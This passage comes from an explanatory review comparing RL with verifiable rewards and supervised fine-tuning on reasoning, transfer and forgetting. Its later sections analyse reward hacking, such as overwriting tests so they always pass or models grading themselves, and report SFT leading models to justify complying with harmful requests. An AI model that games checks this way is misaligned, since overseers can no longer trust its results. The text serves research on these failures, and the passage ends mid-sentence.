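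"Format" here includes more than putting the answer in a box. Wang and colleagues had another model judge whether each response contained the right answer anywhere, and this gave almost the same accuracy as the usual checker, both before and after training. So few of the untrained model's responses had a correct answer only outside the box. But up to about 40% of them ended in repeated text, which may have stopped the model from reaching an answer.

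The remaining 7.4 points depended on the problem. When the researchers reduced the wind problem to its last step, the cube root of 2,048, accuracy reached only 65.4%, no better than with the format reward. They suggest that the full problem leads to more varied reasoning, which gives the model more to explore.

Putting an example in the model's prompt can produce much of the same improvement as training on it. Adding the wind problem and a model-written solution to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's prompt raised its MATH score from 51.0% to 75.4%, compared with 79.2% after RL on that problem. The smaller model gained less from the prompt, reaching 59.0%.

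Training on one problem also depends on how well the model suits the task. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that it worked only where the model was already strong. Wang and colleagues used it to raise Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's MATH score only from 40.8% to 45.8%, though training on 1,209 problems did no better. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that one problem designed to combine several subjects improved reasoning in physics, chemistry and biology, and did better than larger datasets. A single problem can't teach three sciences, so pretraining must have supplied most of the knowledge.

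### When demonstrations are rare

*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model can learn a method in pretraining but rarely use it until RL. In their example, the task is to find the parity of $d$ bits, whether the number of ones is odd or even. A fraction $c$ of the pretraining examples show the steps one bit at a time, and the rest give only the answer.

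Networks can easily learn the step-by-step method, but they would need an impractical number of examples to learn to give the answer directly. After pretraining, the model therefore writes a correct long solution with probability $c$ and otherwise guesses. Half the guesses are right, so its sampled accuracy is $(1+c)/2$.

Greedy decoding hides this ability when $c$ is below one third. A long solution begins by copying the first bit, and half of the short answers match that bit. Once the model has written that bit, the weight on continuing is $c$ and the weight on stopping is $(1-c)/2$. When $c$ is below one third, stopping is more likely, so the model always gives a short answer and does no better than chance.

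RL can change this quickly. Suppose each round trains the model on its own correct responses. All the long solutions survive the filter, but only half of the short ones do, so the odds of a long solution double:

$$c_{n+1} = \frac{2c_n}{1+c_n}$$

Starting from 1%, the share of long solutions passes one third after six rounds. Starting from 0.1%, it takes nine.

The theorem covers a series of linear models, with a checker that reads every step of a long solution. It shows that the number of rounds grows only with $\log\frac{1-c}{c}$, while the number of updates per round grows polynomially in $d$ and $1/c$. If long solutions become exponentially rare as $d$ increases, the guarantee no longer gives a practical training time.

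The same pattern appeared in transformers, the kind of network that language models use. With 50 bits and long solutions in a quarter of the data, greedy accuracy was still at chance after about 10 million pretraining examples. GRPO then raised it to 100% using a tiny fraction of that number of samples.

Greedy accuracy on multiplying two five-digit numbers similarly rose from nearly zero to 100%. When the numbers had seven digits and only 10% of the data included worked solutions, the model didn't learn the long method in pretraining, and RL then failed too.

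### The base-model barrier

*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) studies what happens when the starting model has almost no chance of success on some prompts. It assumes that every prompt has exactly one correct response of $N$ tokens, each chosen from $k$ options. Training adjusts only a final linear layer on top of fixed features. The paper also assumes that some setting of this layer would score each correct token at least $\gamma$ higher than every alternative, given the correct tokens before it.

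If the starting model gives the correct response a probability of at least $\alpha$, a version of the policy gradient can reduce the error on such prompts to $\varepsilon$ with about

$$\frac{1/\alpha + 1/\varepsilon}{\gamma^2}$$

reward checks, ignoring logarithmic factors. The $1/\alpha$ is the average number of tries before the first success. The rest reflects how accurate the final model has to be and how hard the correct tokens are to tell apart.

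The hardest prompts matter for the error over all prompts, so the paper defines the likelihood quantile $Q(\varepsilon)$ as the probability of success that the starting model exceeds on all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of prompts. In the bound, $1/Q(\varepsilon)$ replaces $1/\alpha$, up to a maximum of $k^N$, the number of samples needed when guessing among all possible responses.

Suppose the starting model solves 95% of prompts at least a tenth of the time and can only guess on the other 5%. Reaching an overall error of 10% takes few samples, because the model can ignore the 5% and $1/Q$ is at most 10 on the rest. Reaching an error of 1% requires solving most of the 5%, so the number of samples needed jumps to $k^N$. With 20 yes-or-no decisions, that is about a million.

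In the worst case, no algorithm that learns from the same outcome rewards can do much better. Better pretraining on the same number of labelled examples can't avoid the barrier either. A process reward can avoid it if it checks after every token whether the response is correct so far. The model can then find each token separately, and the $k^N$ in the bound becomes $Nk$. For the 20 decisions, this reduces the factor from about a million to 40.

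Real models show a similar pattern. On MATH problems, Qwen3-8B had a higher likelihood quantile than its base model over most of the range, but both were at zero on the hardest problems. This is weaker than the theorem, because an estimate of zero may only mean that nobody sampled enough responses. In practice, training on easier problems may also help with harder ones, which the worst case rules out, and most real problems have many correct responses.

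### Coverage collapse

Even a good starting model doesn't guarantee fast learning. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, measure a model's coverage by how many samples it needs, on average, to produce a best-scoring response:

$$C_\pi = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi(\text{best responses} \mid x)}\right]$$

A lower number is better. They construct a problem with one prompt and a starting model that needs at most six samples on average. Every response has its own logit, and the policy gradient is exact, so neither sampling noise nor shared weights can cause trouble. Yet to get within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible reward and stay there, training needs at least on the order of

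$$\frac{C_t}{\lambda\sqrt{\varepsilon}} \quad \text{steps, where} \quad C_t = e^{\Theta(1/\sqrt{\varepsilon})}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the learning rate and $C_t$ is the coverage at some point during training. The $\Theta$ means "proportional to, up to constant factors". Reducing the target error to a quarter roughly doubles the exponent.

This can happen because a common, fairly good response can gain probability at the expense of a rare, better one. Suppose the best response scores 1 and has probability 1/6, another scores 0.9 and has probability 0.7, and the rest score 0. The gradient is about 0.034 on the best response's logit and 0.072 on the other's. A small step along this gradient raises the average reward but makes the best response slightly less likely. In the problem that Huang and colleagues construct, the best response's probability becomes exponentially small before it recovers.

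The construction requires partial scores. With a 0/1 reward, every success is a best response, so on a single prompt the average reward is the pass rate, and one can't rise while the other falls. Ordinary RLVR trains one set of weights on many prompts, so the average pass rate could still rise while some prompts get worse, but this mechanism differs from the one in the theorem.

A KL penalty towards the base model doesn't prevent the collapse, because a penalty weak enough to let the model improve is too weak to protect the best response. Huang and colleagues show that penalising distance from a recent policy works better, provided the reference is reset repeatedly during training. The penalty can then be strong between resets, because the small improvements it allows add up.

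If training solved each stage exactly before the next reset, every stage would multiply the relative probability of a response with reward $r$ by $e^{\eta r}$, where a larger $\eta$ means a weaker penalty. With a 0/1 reward and $\eta = 1$, the odds of success would grow by a factor of about 2.7 per stage, so five stages would raise a pass rate of 1% to above 50%.

For linear policies on fixed features, with rewards linear in the same features, a version of PPO provably needs a number of rollouts proportional to $C_{\text{base}}/\varepsilon^3$ when the other quantities are fixed. As in the parity result, a rare success requires a few extra stages but many extra rollouts.

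### New abilities or more reliable ones

These results bear on a dispute about whether RLVR gives a model new abilities or makes it better at using old ones. Much of the dispute began in 2025, when Yue and colleagues compared models on pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. Models trained with RLVR gradually fall behind their base models as $k$ increases, according to Wang and colleagues' summary of the result.

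Suppose, for example, that a base model solves each of two problems 10% of the time, and after RL it always solves one and never the other. Its average accuracy on a single attempt rises from 10% to 50%. But given 64 attempts at each problem, the base model has a 99.9% chance of solving it at least once, while the trained model still solves only one of the two.

Not all the evidence from 2026 shows this loss. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed OLMo-2-1B through 13 checkpoints on grade-school maths. Accuracy on the first attempt rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and the share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. They conclude that the base model already had the knowledge. The initial 94.5% fits that conclusion, but the rise to 96.9% is contrary to the pattern Yue and colleagues found.

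They also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell early checkpoints from late ones using the model's internal activations. The probes scored 0.93 at the final answer (0.5 is chance) but were close to chance on the reasoning steps. Bangera and Gupta take this as a sign that RLVR didn't change the reasoning. But first-attempt accuracy rose by only 3.3 points, so we would expect a small internal change in either case.

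Other work also supports the view that RL mostly brings out abilities the base model already has. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu cite a 2026 result in which sampling from a sharpened version of the base model, without RL, matched or beat RL. Some apparently new behaviour is superficial. *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* (2025) trained a model to find the longest increasing subsequence in a list of numbers. With one reward, the share of responses containing Python code rose from 35.1% to nearly 100%, but the model didn't follow the code step by step to get its answer.

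By contrast, *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) describes RL's contribution in its subtitle as "A Few Decisions the Base Model Would Not Make". A few decisions can matter a great deal. In the task with 20 decisions, suppose RL on shorter problems takes a model from guessing to 90% accuracy on each decision. Its success rate then rises from about one in a million to 12%. The base model could already make each decision correctly, but sampling from it would almost never have produced the complete solution.

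Whether that counts as a new ability depends partly on the number of attempts. On a pass@256 test, a tenfold increase in a small pass rate can look like a new ability. A model with a pass rate of 0.1% solves a problem within 256 attempts 23% of the time, and one with a pass rate of 1% does so 92% of the time.

The multiplication experiment has the same ambiguity. RL appears to have created an ability from almost nothing when measured by greedy accuracy, but pretraining had already taught the model the method. Outcome rewards can teach a model to build longer solutions from steps it sometimes gets right, but some attempts must succeed during training, which a curriculum, for example, can make possible.

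### The comparison with human learners

People seem to learn from far less experience than this. Patel argued in *The sample efficiency black hole* (June 2026) that AI has improved mainly through more and better data, without much progress in how efficiently models learn from it. The essay is now titled *The data black hole at the center of AI*.

Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens by adulthood, while frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. He calls this close to a million-fold difference, though his figures give a ratio anywhere from about 50,000 to over a million. A teenager also learns to drive in about 20 hours. Even if the teenager's 16 years of physical experience count as training, that is far less data than Waymo or Tesla has needed.

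Patel says a model must have some chance of finding the right solution before RL can reinforce it, which is why developers pay for so many expert demonstrations in every field. He adds that GRPO uses hundreds to thousands of rollouts per task, while a student might do a textbook problem once or twice. The well-known DeepSeek-R1-Zero run used fewer, about 26 rollouts per distinct problem, though it trained on some 208,000 problems.

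People don't start from random weights either. *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, which predates Patel's essay, describes learning to drive as fine-tuning after nearly two decades of pretraining. In a 2018 experiment by Dubey and colleagues, people took under two minutes to finish a simple video game. When the researchers disguised objects so that players couldn't recognise ladders, enemies or keys, they took more than 20 minutes.

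Patel answers several versions of this objection. He argues that the human genome, at about 3 gigabytes, is too small to hold a pretrained model, and that if sensory data explained human learning, people who are blind or deaf would be less intelligent, which they aren't. He also thinks prior experience can't explain why models need so much data for each additional skill, when an educated person doesn't need a hundred teachers to learn another programming language.

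Size could explain part of the gap, since larger models learn more from the same data. The earlier essay estimates that the brain has about 150 trillion synapses, roughly 15 times the rumoured number of parameters in one of the largest models. Patel replies that size can't explain all of it. In the standard scaling law for language models, data and parameters reduce the loss separately, so even an infinitely large model would still need about a tenth of the data to reach the same loss. This assumes the law holds far outside the range in which researchers measured it.

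Other respondents dispute what Patel is measuring. A commenter in crescit_eundo's Hacker News thread (2026) about the essay says the fair comparison is with in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from a few examples in its prompt. In *I agree with Dwarkesh that the million-fold sample efficiency gap is real*, oneill c accepts the figure but says it measures "the wrong loop".

The wind problem partly supports this reply, since one worked example in the prompt gave the 7-billion-parameter model most of the gain it got from RL. But much of that gain may have come from finishing answers properly, which is easier to pick up than a new skill. What a model learns from its prompt also doesn't change its weights, so it doesn't carry over to the next conversation.

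In reply to the earlier essay, the researcher Steven Byrnes suggests comparing a person and an algorithm with the same background. If existing algorithms learned as people do, one could spend the equivalent of 18 years exploring games and videos, then learn to drive in 30 hours. Nobody has done this, even though it would be much easier than what Waymo and Tesla do. The essay's author agrees that some ideas are missing, but gives a greatly enlarged EfficientZero V2 about a 60% chance of being able to learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving.

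## Generalisation and forgetting

Most of the comparisons so far tested models on the kind of problem they had trained on. If reward filters incidental detail out of the updates, reinforcement learning should also generalise better than SFT to related tasks and do less damage to the model's other abilities.

Neither prediction follows from the algebra alone. The filter removes what doesn't affect reward on the training problems. Suppose every training prompt for a card game tells the model to count a jack as 10. A model that reads the rule each time earns the same reward as one that assumes it, though only the first could follow a different rule. The filter also doesn't limit side effects on other abilities, which depend on the same weights. The two predictions need separate tests, because a model can apply a new skill to related tasks while losing an old one.

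### Transfer to changed rules

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known test of transfer in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. They trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on two tasks, each with a text version and an image version. In GeneralPoints, the model combines the values of four playing cards into an expression that equals 24. In V-IRL, it follows walking directions through real city streets.

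In each task, one rule changed between training and testing. In the card task, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in testing. In the navigation task, the model trained with compass directions such as "northeast", but had to answer with relative ones such as "slightly left" in testing. The prompt always stated the current rule. RL and SFT started from the same checkpoint and used the same amount of compute.

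| Test with a changed rule | Before | After RL | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Cards, images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

(The navigation scores are the share of individual steps the model got right.)

RL also transferred to unfamiliar images. After training on black cards, success on red ones rose from 23.6% to 41.2% with RL and fell to 13.7% with SFT. After training on routes in New York, success in other cities rose from 16.7% to 77.8% with RL and fell to 11.1% with SFT.

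With changed rules, the gap between RL and SFT comes more from SFT's losses than from RL's gain, which was only about 3 points on the card game. RL also had extra help from a checker, whose verdict on each answer went into the model's context so the model could try again. With the same compute, RL improved the changed-rule score on the text card game by 0.5 points with one round of checking and by 6.0 points with ten, so some of the transfer may come from practice at correcting mistakes.

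The 1.3% in text navigation is probably lower than a model would score by picking relative directions at random. Forgetting how to navigate should only lower the score to about chance, so the model may instead have kept giving absolute directions such as "northeast", which would make almost every answer wrong even if it could still navigate.

### What the SFT models got wrong

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, found this kind of failure in tests on the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. SFT models trained on the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right" never succeeded when the prompt renamed the moves. The researchers then built a version of the puzzle whose prompt asked for numbers but whose checker accepted only the original words. An SFT model based on Qwen2.5-7B solved 93% of these puzzles, compared with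 98% of ordinary ones, which showed that it could still play but was ignoring the instruction to answer in numbers.

Giving the four moves random names in each training example fixed most of this. Larger puzzles remained hard, but including written reasoning in the demonstrations helped with them. The table shows success rates for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Training | Usual puzzles | Moves renamed as letters | Numbers | Symbols | Larger grid | Larger grid, two boxes |
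|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on moves | 98% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 64% | 19% |
| SFT on moves, names varied | 91% | 92% | 89% | 84% | 53% | 9% |
| SFT with reasoning | 100% | 73% | 80% | 22% | 53% | 28% |
| SFT with reasoning, names varied | 100% | 97% | 98% | 100% | 74% | 40% |
| RL | 90% | 76% | 69% | 55% | 34% | 10% |

The fairest comparison with RL is SFT with reasoning but without varied names. This version of SFT did about as well as RL on letters, better on numbers and much worse on arbitrary symbols. Much of the original gap therefore came from training SFT on demonstrations that contained only answers.

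This doesn't make SFT the better method in general. The reasoning came from a Qwen3-8B model that Lin and colleagues had first trained with RL on each task, so the SFT models learned from what RL had found. The RL baseline was also weak. In Sokoban, it gave full reward only for matching a reference player's next move, which is close to imitation, and the Llama model trained this way solved just 43% of the usual puzzles.

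The length of SFT also matters. In *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025) tracked accuracy on the card game with changed rules. An 11-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy peaked at 17.5% early in SFT and then fell to 9.0%, while its accuracy on the trained rule kept rising. RL from that point raised accuracy under the changed rules to 15.4%. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 19.7% to 17.1%, and RL returned it to 19.7%.

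Jin and colleagues conclude that RL mainly repairs the damage from too much SFT, because it did not beat the best SFT checkpoint in either case. When SFT had gone on for too long, RL could no longer repair the damage, which Chu and colleagues also saw. The evidence is thin, though. The percentages match counts out of 234 problems, so Qwen's decline and recovery probably involve only six of them.

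### Transfer from maths to other subjects

Card games and box puzzles are narrow tasks. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base on about 20,000 maths problems with long worked solutions from Qwen3-32B. After one pass through the data, the model showed the usual pattern of a large gain in maths, small gains in some other subjects, and losses in instruction following. When they kept training for eight passes, several scores that had dropped recovered and rose above their starting level.

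The solutions mattered as much as the length of training. The second and third columns of scores come from SFT on the same maths questions. The last column comes from Countdown, a game in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target.

| Test | Before | Short human-written solutions | Long model-written reasoning | Long reasoning on Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 77.8% | 74.8% | 95.1% | 91.5% |
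| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 37.5% | 20.4% | 55.1% | 43.8% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 44.1% | 38.4% | 63.3% | 53.0% |
| Instruction following (IFEval) | 64.2% | 52.8% | 68.9% | 61.3% |

Supervised fine-tuning on the same questions with the same loss function cut the programming score almost in half in one case and raised it by half in another, so the objective alone can't determine whether a model generalises. Training on Countdown raised the science score by 9 points even though the game has no scientific content, which suggests that habits such as checking and backtracking can transfer. The starting model also has to be strong enough, since a 1.7-billion-parameter model gained little or got worse when trained on the same maths data.

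Ren and colleagues also ran GRPO on the same questions with the same number of updates, and SFT did better on all five reasoning tests. They caution that the two methods didn't use equal compute. SFT also used solutions from a much stronger model, whose developers had trained it partly with RL.

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, made the data more comparable. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths alone with GRPO, and its average score on 12 other reasoning tests rose from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on one correct solution per problem transferred less well, even when the solutions came from the RL-trained model. But GRPO had used eight rollouts per problem. When SFT used as many correct solutions as GRPO had found (about 39,000), most of the gap closed. Adding about 98,000 incorrect solutions closed the rest. At that size, a mixture of 90% solutions from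 the RL-trained model and 10% from the larger Qwen3-14B did better than RL.

The benefit from incorrect solutions is hard to reconcile with the filter explanation, because SFT makes them more likely along with the correct ones. Hou and colleagues suggest that failed attempts still contain many sound steps. They also had a language model label the methods in each solution, and found that larger training sets covered more of the rare methods and that models trained on them used those methods more often on other tests. The reward still contributed to the best mixture, since most of its text came from a model that RL had already improved.

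Chaudhry's counting experiment tested the reward more cleanly by training both methods on the model's own answers to the same prompts. GRPO's 10.9-point lead over SFT on filtered samples shrank to 3.0 points on problems outside the trained range, with an interval from −2.5 to +8.5. Any advantage in transfer was therefore too small for the experiment to detect.

For models that handle images, *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also treats the gap as a data problem and tries to close it by filtering the SFT examples.

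### Uneven gains

Averages over many tests can hide how unevenly a model improves. In Hou and colleagues' GRPO run, the model's score rose from 23.3 to 50.1 on a planning benchmark, from 10.9 to 42.9 on BBH (a mixed set of reasoning puzzles), and from 9.2 to 45.7 on MMLU-Pro (a knowledge test with up to ten options per question). These three tests account for almost 8 of the 10 points of average improvement. The score rose by 3.5 points on a Chinese-language exam and by 0.1 on a test of matching flights to travellers' requirements.

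The starting score on MMLU-Pro is about what guessing would give, and one of the SFT models scored only 1.1%. Guessing would score far higher than that, so the grader probably failed to find an answer in most of that model's responses. Some of the apparent transfer from maths to general knowledge may therefore come from learning to finish with an answer the grader can find, as in the runs on a single problem.

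Better results on the trained task don't guarantee better transfer. In Chaudhry's runs, adding harder prompts to the easy ones raised GRPO's score on the trained kind of problem by 4.4 points. Its score on other kinds fell by 3.0 points, though the interval from −7.3 to +1.2 includes zero. Lin and colleagues' RL model solved 90% of ordinary Sokoban puzzles but 34% of those on a larger grid.

An outcome reward can favour a shortcut over a general method when both give correct answers in training. Suppose a model uses the general method 5% of the time and the shortcut 45%, and fails otherwise. If each option has its own logit, the expected gradient on that logit is the option's probability times its advantage, which is $0.05 \times 0.5 = 0.025$ for the general method and $0.45 \times 0.5 = 0.225$ for the shortcut. If training follows the exact gradient until the pass rate reaches 95%, use of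 the general method falls from 5% to about 2.6%, even though its advantage is always positive. The model is then worse than before on any problem where only the general method works.

Some transfer is unwanted. In experiments by Ren and colleagues, SFT on long mathematical reasoning made models more likely to comply with harmful requests. The models often justified answering, for instance by calling the request educational. Such justifications appeared in 67.3% of responses after training with the reasoning, 31.0% after training on the same solutions without it, and 6.3% before training. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model learned to persist through obstacles and came to treat its own refusal as an obstacle.

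### RL's Razor

The evidence in favour of RL is stronger for forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths, science questions or tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. They ran both RL and SFT with dozens of settings and compared models that had reached similar scores on the new task. RL left scores on unrelated tests nearly unchanged, even without a KL penalty, while SFT lowered them, most steeply in the maths experiment.

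To look for the cause, the researchers built a version of the problem small enough that they could train a network to completion many times. They first trained a three-layer network to recognise handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They then trained it only to tell even digits from odd ones, counting any even digit as a correct answer for a picture of an even digit. They measured forgetting as the drop in accuracy on the clothing pictures.

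Across methods and settings, forgetting followed a single curve when plotted against the KL divergence from the starting model on the new task. The curve accounted for 96% of the variation in the small network and 71% in the language models. In the small network, the size of the weight change accounted for only 34% to 58%, depending on the measure used, and changes in internal activations for 52% to 55%. The KL here averages over the starting model's responses. Averaging over the trained model's responses, as in the definition used earlier, gave 93%. A developer can therefore estimate forgetting from the new task, without testing every old ability.

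#### The algorithm or the solution

RL might preserve old abilities because of how it updates the model, or because of the solution it reaches. The digit task can distinguish these explanations, since many patterns of answers are equally correct. Suppose the starting model, when shown an even digit, answers "4" 30% of the time, "8" 10% of the time, and an odd digit the remaining 60%. The always-correct pattern closest to the starting model keeps the three-to-one ratio, answering "4" 75% of the time and "8" 25%.

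When Shenfeld and colleagues calculated this closest solution and used it as the target for SFT, the network forgot less than one trained with RL. Two arbitrary sets of correct labels gave SFT different trade-offs between learning and forgetting, but both fell on the same KL curve. In another test, SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained model matched RL's trade-off. In these experiments, the solution each method reached explains the difference in forgetting, and SFT can reach a good solution given the right targets.

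The paper *RL's Razor* is named after RL's tendency to find solutions near the starting model. It proves that, under idealised conditions, policy-gradient training with a 0/1 reward ends at the perfect policy with the smallest KL divergence from the starting model. Ordinary gradient steps tend to end nearby, but not necessarily at the nearest perfect policy. In the shortcut example, the nearest perfect policy would use the general method 10% of the time, because that was the method's share of the starting model's successes, but training with the exact gradient reduced its use to below 3%.

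They also tested whether penalising failures protects old abilities. On the science questions, a policy gradient that learned only from successes did about as well as GRPO. SimPO, which learns from fixed pairs of correct and incorrect answers, behaved like SFT. Only the methods that sampled from the current model preserved old abilities.

### How fresh the samples have to be

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion with larger models. They trained each model on one task and measured the average drop in its scores on the other tasks and on maths and safety tests. The SFT data came from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Each cell below shows the gain on the trained task, then the drop elsewhere, in percentage points.

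| Model and method | Instruction following (IFEval) | Knowledge (MMLU) | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, SFT | 25.2 / 27.8 | 11.1 / 38.5 | 25.5 / 36.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, REINFORCE | 17.8 / 7.7 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 7.5 / −0.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GRPO | 18.4 / 3.4 | 14.6 / −0.2 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SFT | 24.2 / 5.6 | 9.4 / 14.6 | 10.4 / 29.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, REINFORCE | 5.7 / 2.9 | 6.4 / −0.6 | 11.9 / −0.1 |
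| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 17.0 / 0.2 | 8.4 / 0.2 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient without GRPO's group advantages, preserved old abilities about as well as GRPO in most cases. However, it sometimes learned much less, which makes forgetting easier to avoid. Removing the KL penalty from GRPO made little difference except when Llama models trained on instruction following.

Forgetting also depended on how fresh the SFT data were. SFT on correct answers that the starting model had written before training still caused severe forgetting. When the model wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data, SFT matched ordinary SFT's accuracy with little or no forgetting. Sampling once per pass takes much less compute than sampling at every step.

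RL's Razor doesn't easily explain why the older samples failed. The starting model's correct answers are samples from the closest perfect policy, so SFT on them trains towards a nearly ideal target. One likely reason for the failure is that repeated passes over a fixed pool of answers reinforce its sampling noise. Chen and colleagues also report that KL didn't always predict forgetting in their experiments.

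Researchers have used a simulation with bell curves to suggest why RL tends to forget less than SFT. When a single curve had to represent both old and new behaviour, SFT kept slightly more of the old than RL did. With a separate curve for each, RL moved the new curve into place and left the old one alone, while SFT lost 12% of the overlap with the old behaviour. They argue that a language model is closer to the two-curve case, but the single-curve result shows that RL doesn't always forget less.

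Kevin Lu's experiments at Thinking Machines Lab show the value and limits of training a model on its own samples. The lab wanted Qwen3-8B to learn from internal company documents without becoming a worse assistant. Adding general chat responses to the training data helped, and responses from Qwen3-8B itself preserved its chat abilities better than responses from the larger Qwen3-32B.

But Lu also found that SFT degrades instruction following even when a model trains on its own unfiltered samples. The first update should not change the model on average, but any finite batch has accidental patterns, and each update moves the model a little further from the one that generated the samples. Chaudhry's coin-flip run lost accuracy even with fresh samples.

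### Which cause the evidence supports

The choice of SFT data is the best-supported explanation for SFT's apparent disadvantage in transfer. Varied prompts, written reasoning, longer training and more solutions per problem each removed a large part of that disadvantage without any change to the loss function.

The best-supported explanation for why RL causes less forgetting than SFT is that it trains on fresh samples from the current model. Smaller steps also reduce forgetting, but they don't seem to be enough for SFT to match RL. Chen and colleagues reduced forgetting by cutting the SFT learning rate from 0.0001 to 0.00001, but the model then fell short on the new task even after more passes through the data. Shenfeld and colleagues tried many settings for both methods, and SFT still caused more forgetting than RL at equal accuracy on the new task.

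Fresh sampling and the reward filter are complementary explanations. Incidental features cancel only when the responses come from the current model, so the filter needs on-policy data to work. Without a useful reward, fresh samples add only noise to training. The successful alternatives to RL all got information about success from a checker, an RL-trained model or calculated labels, but they worked without the policy-gradient objective and the penalty for failures.

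### Reweighting the demonstrations

If forgetting depends on how far training moves a model from its starting point, SFT might avoid some of it by giving less weight to improbable tokens. Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT) does this, but it also gives little weight to facts and methods the model lacks. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) look for a compromise between limiting forgetting and learning new material in *InfoSFT*.

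They ask which weights would bring the model closest to the demonstrator if it may move only a limited KL distance. The answer depends on how much more probable the token is for the demonstrator than for the model. Since the demonstrator's probabilities are usually unknown, they substitute a constant of 0.93, close to the average probability that models give the tokens of their own correct answers. For a token to which the model gives probability $q$, the weight is

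$$w(q) = q\,\big[\text{logit}(0.93) - \text{logit}(q)\big]_+ \qquad \text{where} \quad \text{logit}(q) = \ln\frac{q}{1-q}$$

and the subscript + means that negative values become zero.

| Model's probability for the token | SFT weight | DFT weight | InfoSFT weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| 10% | 1 | 0.10 | 0.48 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.50 | 1.29 |
| 90% | 1 | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 99% | 1 | 0.99 | 0 |

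InfoSFT gives the most weight to tokens to which the model assigns neither very low nor very high probability. When two Qwen models and one Llama model were trained on 100,000 maths solutions, InfoSFT beat both SFT and DFT on maths tests. All methods used the same learning rate in this experiment, so differences in the effective size of the updates could explain part of the gain. A second experiment on science questions varied the learning rate and the number of passes over the data, and InfoSFT still gave the best trade-off between learning the new task and keeping old abilities.

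Supervised training can therefore get some of the same protection without a reward or fresh samples. Sabbaghi and colleagues mainly compared InfoSFT with SFT and DFT, so their results don't show how much of RL's advantage InfoSFT recovers. InfoSFT's weights also depend only on the model's confidence. If the model gives "so" and "thus" about equal probability, the demonstrator's choice gets close to the maximum weight, while a decisive step that the model gives a 1% probability gets about a twentieth as much.

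## When reward tracks the wrong thing

The covariance identity applies to the reward the checker computes. If the checker accepts some wrong answers, the policy gradient reinforces whatever produces them, just as it reinforces sound reasoning.

### A choice that fools the checker

Suppose the toy model gets one more yes-or-no choice: whether to use an exploit, such as overwriting the tests so that they always pass. The checker returns 1 if the response is correct, uses the exploit, or both. Let $q$ be the probability that the model decides correctly and $e$ the probability that it uses the exploit. The expected gradient on each logit is the variance of the choice times the difference the choice makes to the average reward:

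$$\text{correct decision: } q(1-q)\,(1-e) \qquad\qquad \text{exploit: } e(1-e)\,(1-q)$$

Each expression equals the probability of the choice times $(1-q)(1-e)$, the share of responses that the checker rejects. The gradient therefore reinforces the exploit in the same way as a correct solution, and it more strongly reinforces whichever choice the model already makes more often.

Suppose the model starts by using the exploit 1% of the time and deciding correctly 50% of the time. If training follows the exact gradient until 99% of responses pass, correct decisions rise to 99% and use of the exploit rises only to about 1.1%. If the model instead starts by deciding correctly 0.1% of the time, the same training raises use of the exploit to 99% and correct decisions only to 0.11%. Both runs end with the same measured pass rate. Exploits are therefore a bigger danger on problems the model rarely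 solves.

*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* tested whether models trained with RL would learn to exploit loopholes. Each of its four games had one, such as a flawed metric or a chance for the model to grade itself. The models often learned to use the loopholes without being told to.

### Traits that spread along with success

A trait can also become more common without fooling anyone. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive an equation for how much any trait changes in one update. Let $s$ be a score for how strongly a response shows the trait, $T$ the average score, and $\omega$ the response's probability after the update divided by its probability before. Then

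$$\Delta T = \text{Cov}(\omega, s) + \mathbb{E}[\omega\,\Delta s]$$

This is the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes the average of a trait. The second term is zero for a trait visible in the text, because the score of a given response doesn't change. The term matters only if that score can change, as it can when researchers measure the trait inside the model.

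Suppose half of a model's responses succeed, and 60% of the successes but 20% of the failures contain a confident summary. Overall, 40% of the responses contain one. An update that doubled the probability of every success and removed every failure would raise that share to 60%, even if the summaries had no effect on the reward.

The equation is an exact identity, and calculating $\omega$ takes the updated model. When Soubki and colleagues found that their estimates closely tracked the measured changes, they confirmed that the sampling was accurate, but they didn't predict which traits would spread. A prediction needs a model of the update. For a small step along the exact policy gradient with learning rate $\eta$, the change in a visible trait is approximately

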